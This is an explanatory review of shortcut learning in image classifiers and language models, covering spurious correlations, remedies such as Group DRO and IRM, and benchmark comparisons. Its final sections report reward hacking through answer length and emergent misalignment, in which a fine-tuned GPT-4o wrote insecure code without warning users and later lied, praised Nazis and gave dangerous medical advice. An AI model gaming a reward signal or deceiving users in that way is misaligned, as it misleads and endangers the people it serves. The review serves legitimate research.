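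The best way to balance classes depends on which class contains the minority examples. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for each waterbird. Discarding landbirds until the classes are equal leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, discarding photographs of people who aren't blond worked well because the rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class and loses no examples. Sampling blond people more often instead showed the network the same few blond men repeatedly. The network overfit to them, and its accuracy on new blond men collapsed during long training.

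Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that a network relies less on the shortcut, because a larger network may be more accurate on all groups. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained language models had higher average and worst-group accuracy in judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, but that the gap between the two did not change.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

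A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A *vision transformer* makes weaker assumptions. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses *self-attention* to let every patch draw information from every other. All its information about how the patches are arranged comes from *positional encodings*, numbers added to each patch to mark its place.

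In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square to every training image in four standard datasets, at a position that depended on the class. They then tested the trained networks on images without the square. Transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks in between.

This ranking does not match how restrictive the architectures are, since a fully connected network assumes even less about images than a transformer. The test also favours convolutional networks because the shortcut was a position, which their design makes hard to use, as in the stars and moons example.

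*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, a follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), used shortcuts that differed in brightness as well as position. Transformers without positional encodings made almost no use of the real content of the images. Removing the encodings restricts a network further, because it no longer has information about how the patches fit together. Recognizing a digit or a shoe depends on that information, but a bright square can be detected from a single patch. The restriction therefore probably made the core feature harder to use while leaving the shortcut as easy to use as before.

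Suhail and Sethi also found that large learning rates increased reliance on the square, the opposite of what Barsbey and colleagues reported. The difference may come from the data. Barsbey and colleagues attributed the benefit of large learning rates to minority examples that come to dominate the loss, and there are no such examples when the square correctly predicts the label of every training image.

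The ranking of architectures can change with the shortcut. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a small transformer on images of four shapes with four textures, where texture strongly predicted shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the convolutional network classified the shape correctly 5.6% of the time and the transformer 3.8%. On textured digits, a small attention-based network was far more robust than a convolutional one. Both networks first trained on digits whose texture always matched the digit, then had one pass of fine-tuning. When texture and digit conflicted, the attention-based network classified 48.0% of the digits correctly and the convolutional network 3.2%.

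Differences within one type of architecture can be larger than differences between types. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled images finely enough to break up the parts of objects, convolutional networks kept between 24.0% (EfficientNet) and 64.7% (ConvNeXt V2) of their original accuracy, and the vision transformer fell between the two. Modern training alone moved the ResNet-50 across most of that range.

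### What pretraining fixes

Pretraining explains some of the disagreement about transformers. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds after pretraining them on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The table gives the range of worst-group accuracy, in percent, across three networks of each kind.

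| Pretraining | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 41.8–46.7 | 60.3–64.9 |
| ImageNet-21k | 71.7–89.3 | 75.1–80.5 |

Every convolutional network did better than every transformer after training on the smaller collection, but the two best transformers were ahead after training on the larger one. The two sets of transformers also differed in their data augmentation, so the amount of data may not account for the whole change.

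The description-length formula suggests a possible reason. Marty and colleagues point out that a pretrained network already contains much of what it needs to represent a complicated core feature, so less remains to be described. If earlier training cut the core rule in the worked case from 1,000 bits to 300, the core rule would give a shorter total description than the shortcut beyond 800 examples instead of 3,600. A transformer's design contains less knowledge about images, so pretraining can help it more.

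Pretrained models still need fine-tuning examples that contradict the shortcut. Ghosal and colleagues found that transformers made many errors on hard tests when such examples were scarce.

### Traces of the camera

A large collection can contain shortcuts of its own. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels, including traces of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. These traces can correlate with the subject of a picture. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

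The researchers tested whether such traces affect which images pretrained *encoders* treat as similar. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They labelled each test image according to the images whose lists were closest to its own. In one version, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had different compression. In the second version, they reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both.

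Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to compression than those trained on ImageNet-1k. The link between compression and class is also stronger in ImageNet-21k (0.067 versus 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). But both values are small and the two groups of encoders differed in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the stronger link caused the greater sensitivity.

In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its images used that setting. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, a ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression. When the link was strong, the network also became less accurate on ordinary images, and its features contained more information about resizing and camera make, which had not been tied to the classes. They found a similar effect with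 captions, using three sets of 6.4 million images that differed in how closely camera settings correlated with subject. The encoder trained on the set with the strongest correlation was the most sensitive and the least accurate.

ImageNet-21k therefore helped networks on Waterbirds but made them more sensitive to compression. The controlled experiment suggests that this sensitivity came from the link between subject and camera, because it rose with the strength of that link while the number of images stayed the same. This explanation is simpler than the upper limit in Marty and colleagues' account, where more data makes extra cues worth learning. A larger collection is safer only if it also breaks more of the links between subject and camera.

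The DINO encoders, which learn without labels or captions, were less sensitive to camera traces but still affected by them. These networks learn to match altered views of the same image, and camera traces can help with that too.

Reducing the sensitivity often improved accuracy on unusual images. Adding blur, colour changes and grayscale to the training of a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. These changes also discourage reliance on ordinary colour, so the gain may have little to do with cameras. In a more specific test, the researchers trained one extra layer to remove compression traces from encoders that were already trained. This helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes hurt DINOv2, which had little sensitivity to remove.

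### Could the networks represent the core rule?

The usual explanation of shortcuts assumes that a network can represent both the core rule and the shortcut, which was true in most of these experiments. The large networks that failed on blond men did well after the researchers balanced the groups, so their failure came from a preference for the shortcut. The clearest exception is the smallest transformer that Ghosal and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which would have done better with a weaker restriction on what it could represent. It could not fit its training data, reaching only 81.6% accuracy on the worst training group, and its worst-group test accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 89.3% for the largest transformer.

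Penalizing squared weights can make a model rely on a shortcut even when the label doesn't depend on it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies labels that depend only on a core feature, plus noise. With enough examples, ordinary linear regression without a penalty learns no spurious correlation on average. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are each 1 or −1 and agree 95% of the time, and the label equals the core feature. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, they are about 0.73 and 0.23, because splitting the weight between two correlated features keeps the squares small.

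They then passed the inputs through a very large number of random nonlinear units and trained only the last layer, with no penalty. They proved that this much more flexible model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty. The size of that equivalent penalty depends on how nonlinear the units are, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the number of input features. On one dataset, it was about 0.05 with tanh units, enough to produce a clear spurious correlation, and about 0.005 with almost linear units, which produced almost none.

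Whether weakening a restriction helps therefore depends on which additional rules it lets the network learn. Flexibility to memorize exceptions increased reliance on shortcuts when researchers used weighted losses to counter them, while flexibility to represent birds or shapes accurately reduced it, especially after pretraining. "Low bias" covers both kinds of flexibility, so knowing that a network has low bias is not enough to predict whether it will use the shortcut.

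## What a network encodes, what it uses, and how its reliance can be changed

The networks that Vasudeva and colleagues trained relied on a digit rather than a vehicle. Retraining only the last layer fixed most of their errors, so the earlier layers must already have carried information about the vehicle. A network *encodes* a feature if someone can read the feature's value from its internal activations, the numbers its units output. It *uses*, or relies on, the feature only if changing the feature also changes the network's output.

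Suppose the units just before the last layer compute b, which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g, which is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The last layer outputs 0.5b + 1.5g, and a positive output means "waterbird". A duck in a forest gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. The network encodes the type of bird perfectly, but its label always follows the background. Swapping the two weights would make every label correct without changing the earlier layers.

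### Reading the bird from a network that follows the background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for this situation in real networks. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary photographs and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

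| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background during training. It failed on most such birds in the test, but recognized them almost as well as the other networks did once the background was removed. Worst-group accuracy can also be low for reasons other than the shortcut. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds and so could not have learned the shortcut, but it still scored only 75.2% on ordinary photographs, presumably because it had not learned to ignore scenery.

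Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied much of the ability to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small ResNets from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half, which always determined the label, showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to classify the bottom half from the network's activations. Blanking out the top half would have been a less clean test, because a black square looks more like a 1 than a 0.

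When the top digit always matched the label, the networks got 0% of the worst group right. The linear classifier could still read the bottom half accurately if it showed digits or clothing, but not cars and trucks. When the top digit matched in 99% or 95% of the images, the classifier could read all three kinds of bottom half nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. A shortcut that is much simpler than the core feature and has no exceptions can therefore stop a network from encoding the core feature well. In the less extreme cases, the network learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. This is compatible with the complete reliance on one cue that Shah and colleagues found, because they measured what networks use, not what they encode.

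### Retraining the last layer

This suggests a simple remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are equally common. The set contains every held-out example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. The table shows percent accuracy before and after this change. In the sentence-pair task, the network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and words such as "never" are the shortcut.

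| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Training a new last layer on the original training examples works less well than training it on held-out ones. This is probably because the earlier layers have already memorized the exceptions, so the new layer can fit them without using the core feature.

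Retraining the last layer was much less effective at reducing reliance on texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape rather than texture 21.4% of the time on the conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. A new last layer, trained on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the label, raised this to 34.0%, far below the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network on such pictures. Most of that difference must come from what the earlier layers compute.

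### Which layers are responsible

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes. They divided networks into six consecutive blocks and compared training on *clean* data, where the shortcut carried no information about the label, with training on *skewed* data, where it almost always matched the label. They then trained mixed networks, with some blocks learning from clean data and others from skewed data at the same time.

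If the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data, the extra error over a fully clean network measures how much core information the early blocks have lost, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call *forgetting*. The reverse combination measures how far the early blocks *encode* the shortcut in a way that leads later blocks to use it. Adding one block at a time to the early part gives each block's share. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, skewed training raised the error on clean test photographs from 2.1% to 18.2%. The table divides this increase among the blocks, in percent.

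| Measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the shortcut | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Forgetting the core feature | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is spread through the network, with shallow layers mainly encoding the shortcut and deep layers mainly losing the core feature. This only partly conflicts with the claim by Kirichenko and colleagues that retraining the last layer is sufficient. By the figures in the second row, a last layer trained on clean data would remove about two thirds of the damage and leave an error of about 7.5%. Across four architectures and three datasets, the last layer's share of forgetting ranged from 67% to 88% when the skew was strongest. Retraining the last layer is therefore a good first repair, but not a sufficient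 one.

"Shallow" is also an imprecise description. For this ResNet, the fifth of six blocks contributed most to encoding the background. In photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut, that block contributed about 60% in all four architectures. In a small transformer, the second and third blocks did most of the encoding of a watermark. The depth seems to depend on how abstract the shortcut is. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that individual neurons partly separate shortcut features from others, to a degree that differs between architectures, so no single layer or set of neurons is the right place to intervene in every network.

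### What one training distribution cannot reveal

Last-layer retraining requires a balanced set of examples, so someone has to know which feature to balance. They cannot learn this from the training data alone.

Suppose two clients have the same photographs with the same labels, 1 or 0, and the bird and the background agree in every photograph. One client wants to sort birds. The other wants to sort habitats, a task for which the background is the relevant feature, as Steinmann and colleagues point out. Any training procedure receives the same data from both clients, so it produces the same network, or the same mix of networks if it involves chance. For a duck in a forest, the first client wants the label 1 and the second wants 0. If the network gives the label 1 to a share p of such photographs, its accuracy on them is p for the first client and 1 − p for the second, which averages one half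 whatever the value of p. More photographs of the same kind, a larger network or a different optimizer cannot raise this average. The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, but it needs only two possible targets, both of which people might want, instead of a uniform weighting over all targets.

Exceptions in the training data weaken the argument. The standard Waterbirds training set contains all four combinations of bird and background, and the label follows the bird in each. We can assume that only the proportions of these four groups will change, although this assumption does not come from the data. Enough data would then determine the right answer for every combination. The network could still fail because its data is finite and because of its inductive bias. A different bias, such as one towards the equal margins that Puli and colleagues favour, can help without group labels.

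The argument is strongest when the core feature is noisy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) coloured handwritten digits so that the digit predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and the colour did so 85% of the time on average. The same pooled data could come from a task in which colour is the stable cue and the digit is not. A learner that used the more predictive cue would rely on colour.

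Arjovsky and colleagues argue that researchers often collect data from several writers, hospitals or countries, then shuffle it together before splitting it into training and test sets. This removes the record of which correlations changed from one source to another, which could help identify the spurious ones.

Every remedy therefore has to add information or another inductive bias. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for all training examples, only for a validation set used to choose settings, or not at all.

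### Group DRO adds a group label to every example

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

During training, Group DRO increases the weight of the groups that currently have the highest loss. Someone must first label every training example by group, which requires identifying the shortcut in advance. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy, in percent, that Sagawa and colleagues reported when they introduced Waterbirds, first for ordinary training and then for Group DRO.

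| Training | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | no gain from the penalty |
| Stopped early | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks fit almost every training example, so even the worst group has almost no training loss left to reduce. The new objective therefore makes a large difference only when a strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from memorizing the exceptions. The weighted losses in the experiments on model size likewise made a large difference only when memorization was limited.

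Networks also generalize less well on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they tune. This adds 0.134C for the 56 waterbirds on land, about eight times the 0.017C for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm then gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone.

### Just Train Twice assumes that shortcuts come first

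Labelling every example is expensive, so *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed inferring the exceptions from a network's mistakes. The method stops training a first network early, then trains a second on data with many copies of the examples the first got wrong.

The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that its mistakes are mostly minority examples. If it learned the core feature first, its mistakes would be birds that are hard to classify. A network trained for too long also memorizes the minority examples, leaving no mistakes to collect.

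Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on hair colour. Across these and two text tasks, the method closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

The first network's mistakes only partly matched the assumption. They included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, as intended. But by Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of all the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Leaving these waterbirds out of the second stage lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so some of the method's benefit comes from balancing the classes.

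The method also needs more information than its description suggests, because Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of copies by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. But with only 119 labelled validation photographs, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%.

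Automatically inferred group labels are an unreliable substitute for true ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared remedies using true group labels with remedies using inferred ones. The inferred labels sometimes gave better results, but for some datasets they were too poor to use.

It is also unclear whether such methods succeed because they find exceptions. *Learning from Failure* trains two networks at once, the first deliberately biased, and trains the second with more weight on examples that are hard for the first. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that this method scored 79.1% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 64.9% for ordinary training. When all minority examples were removed from the training set, the scores fell to 61.5% and 46.4%.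 The method kept its lead of about 15 points with no exceptions left to find, so part of its advantage must come from something else.

### Invariant risk minimization adds environments

Arjovsky and colleagues use a different kind of label, which records where each example came from. An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital. Part of the network, Φ, turns an input into features, and a final classifier w turns the features into an answer. *Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

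minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), with w the best classifier on Φ in each environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

Here w multiplies the network's output. The slope is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not lower an environment's loss.

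In the coloured-digit data, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For a network that relies on colour, the output that minimises the logistic loss is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the first and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in the second. No single output is best in both, so the penalty cannot be zero. The digit agreed with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so for a network that relies on the digit, the best output is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 in each, and the penalty is zero.

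In the test environment, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network trained on grey images, which could not use colour, scored 73.0% in the test. Colour was the better cue in the pooled data, and the environment labels were needed to detect that it was unstable.

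This works only if the shortcut's correlation varies during training. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have passed the test as easily as the digit. Likewise, a chest tube that accompanies treated collapsed lungs in every hospital would look like a stable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, enough sufficiently different environments guarantee a predictor that stays invariant in new ones. However, the number required grows with the number of inputs, and they have no such proof for nonlinear networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a problem with inputs of only two bits in which the method's practical version does worse than ordinary training.

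### Training networks that disagree

Another approach trains several networks that all fit the labelled examples but rely on different cues, and leaves the choice between them until later, so the core feature need not be identified during training. Pagliardini and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that trains a second network to agree with the labels on the training set and to disagree with the first network on a set of unlabelled examples. If the first network goes by the background and the unlabelled set includes ducks in forests, the second has to find some other rule, perhaps one based on the bird.

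The first addition is the unlabelled examples, which must include cases where the cues conflict. If they show ducks only on water, forcing the networks to disagree just makes one of them wrong. The second addition is the information used to choose between the networks, such as a label for one duck in a forest or a person's judgment about which cue makes sense.

A rule can disagree with the shortcut without being a sensible alternative. Among the 64 rules that fit the earlier example with three cues, "follow the water" labels a duck in a forest a landbird, while "follow the feet" and "odd number of yeses" both label it a waterbird. The method therefore still depends on the network's simplicity bias to choose the feet rule over the odd-number rule. It assumes that the core rule is among the simplest alternatives once the shortcut is excluded.

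### Careful comparisons with ordinary training

Each of these methods beat ordinary training in the experiments that introduced it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how well such gains hold up. It introduced *DomainBed*, a common test for nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several *domains*, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A network trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network designs, data augmentation and number of attempts at choosing its settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

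The table gives average test accuracy in percent for three ways of choosing the settings. Here Group DRO treats each domain as a group.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

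No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. On coloured digits, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the researchers chose settings on the test domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they chose them on the training domains. As with Just Train Twice, much of the benefit depended on the information used to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

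The DomainBed result is compatible with the large gains on Waterbirds. Apart from the coloured digits, DomainBed's domains mostly change how objects look without reversing a cue that had indicated the label. Its domain labels, such as "cartoon", also don't mark which examples contradict a shortcut, whereas Waterbirds group labels do. DomainBed is strong evidence against expecting these methods to improve out-of-distribution accuracy in general, but weaker evidence about what they can do once someone has identified the shortcut.

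Later comparisons found similar results, with some exceptions. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine sources such as video, sound and text. They describe the gains of specialized methods as marginal, which fits their results on judging sentiment (66.6% for the best method, 65.6% for ordinary training) but understates those on diagnosing motor faults (78.2% and 69.9%). The ranking of methods also varied between tasks. The method that did best on some tests of recognizing actions in kitchens came last on motor faults, below ordinary training.

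On still images, the gains remain small. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the strongest method listed for the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches scored 86.4%, against 83.8% for ordinary training. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had obtained 85.7% with ordinary training in 2020. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method beat ordinary training on three datasets when only the last part of the network was trained. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

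Progress on Waterbirds has also been slow. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports 91.2% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got in 2022 by retraining one layer. In a harder test with a whole group missing from the training data, the newer method did better than its competitors but reached only 59.6%.

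Data from the setting where people will use the network can help more than any of these methods. In the motor experiments of Dong and colleagues, a network trained directly on the target conditions scored 99.9%, almost 22 points above the best method without such data.

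## Which correlations language models pick up

Engineers rarely train a language model for a task from scratch. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the same weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as labelled sentence pairs or questions with good answers. The model already has features for grammar, topic, tone and much else, so fine-tuning mostly changes how it uses them. Learning a rule that uses strong existing features requires only a small change to the weights. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the preference bias that determines which rule the model learns from the fine-tuning data.

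### Judging sentences by their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence entails another. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, and trained three older kinds of network on the same data. They suspected that the models would learn three rules that need little understanding of the sentences. For each rule, the table gives a case where it fails, along with how many MNLI training pairs support it and how many contradict it.

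| Answer "entailed" if the second sentence | Case where this fails | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The judge was thanked by the lawyer → The judge thanked the lawyer | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The lawyer near the judge slept → The judge slept | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical part of the first | If the lawyer sang, the judge left → The lawyer sang | 1,004 | 58 |

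Their test, HANS, has 30,000 new pairs built from 30 templates. All three rules give the answer "entailed" wherever they apply, which is right for half of the pairs. BERT scored 84.1% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the correct answer was "entailed". When it was not, most of their scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did equally well on both halves.

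BERT could represent a better rule. Earlier work had found that it tracks which noun a verb agrees with, and this requires telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. The original data had offered little evidence against the word-overlap rule. Only 261 pairs contradicted it, and 133 of those had a negation only in the first sentence, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". The learner's bias also mattered, since a network that received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input did better on the second rule than the others trained on the same data.

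The added pairs could also teach new shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues left out pairs in which a passive first sentence entails the second, but kept pairs in which it doesn't. BERT then got 0% of the omitted kind right, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "not entailed".

*UNMASK* (2026) repeated the experiment, and BERT again behaved this way, scoring 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the overlap pairs without entailment. A method that automatically searches for shortcuts and trains the model not to depend on them raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs.

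### Newer models without the nouns

Gemma 3 1B, a small recent model, scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). A model that always answered "entailed" would score 50%, so we cannot tell from this result whether Gemma follows word overlap or fails in some other way. Amplifying the parts of the network that process certain long-range grammatical links raised the score to 54.9%, so the model may encode some grammar that it underuses.

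*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested larger models on sentence pairs with all the nouns removed. Without nouns, a reader often cannot tell what a sentence is about, so a model that still does well must be using other cues. The table shows the percentage of its above-chance performance that each model kept on MNLI and on RTE, a second entailment dataset. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was fine-tuned on each dataset, and the other models answered without fine-tuning.

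| Model | MNLI accuracy, full sentences | Kept without nouns, MNLI | Kept without nouns, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 37 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 17 |

With nouns removed, the fine-tuned model kept the most performance on MNLI, as we would expect if fine-tuning had taught it cues specific to that dataset. On RTE, two of the newer models kept more than it did, so newer models are not simply less dependent on such cues. Some of the remaining performance is legitimate, because verbs and negations carry meaning. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI pairs, up from 38%, and correcting the scores for this reduced its loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9.

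*Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in questions about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. All nine frontier models lost accuracy on both sets of questions, by an average of 29.6 points on one and 18.0 on the other. The models evidently rely on associations between particular words. But people also use what they know about hammers and feathers to predict what happens when someone drops one, so this reliance is a shortcut only if the task is meant to depend on the structure of the question alone.

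### Longer answers and higher scores

A *reward model* is usually a language model that engineers fine-tune to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and it estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A reward model is trained with the logistic loss on the difference between two answers' scores, so it can lower the loss by favoring any property that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a reward model that ignores content can still improve on guessing by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

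*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that people tended to prefer longer answers in a widely used collection of human preferences. Current reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. On a standard test set, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 for an AllenAI reward model and 0.27 for a Skywork one, although their developers had tried to remove length bias during training. A correction based on the models' internal activations failed to generalize to this test set, where it raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.44.

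A correlation between length and reward does not by itself prove a bias, because length is informative about quality for some questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two remedies that reduced the correlation but also made the reward models worse at predicting preferences. On prompts where people favour the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user, answers in a certain position, and particular styles. If engineers suppress only one of these cues, a model trained to get high scores can exploit another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that if the length cue is not suppressed, such a model can raise its score by writing more, whether or not the answer improves.

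### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A fine-tuning set can also fit descriptions much more abstract than word overlap or length. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

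Because the training examples contain only requests for code, the answers fit both "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm the user". In a control experiment, GPT-4o was trained on the same answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The broad change therefore depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the code, not just on the code itself.

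### Why the general rule may be easier

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed that models learn the general rule because it is easier to reach. They compared general and narrow solutions and found the general one much more efficient and stable, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are slightly disturbed.

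A linear model shows how existing features could produce this difference. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts the weights on two features. One is active for every request and has size 3, and the other is active only for code and has size 1, so a request for code has inputs (3, 1) and any other request has (3, 0). Training has to raise a "harmful answer" output by 1 on requests for code. A weight of 1 on the code feature alone would do this, but so would a weight of 1/3 on the shared feature alone, and the squared size of that change is a ninth as large. Gradient descent from zero moves along (3, 1) and stops at weights of (0.3, 0.1). This raises the output by 0.9 on requests unrelated to code, almost as much as on the training examples.

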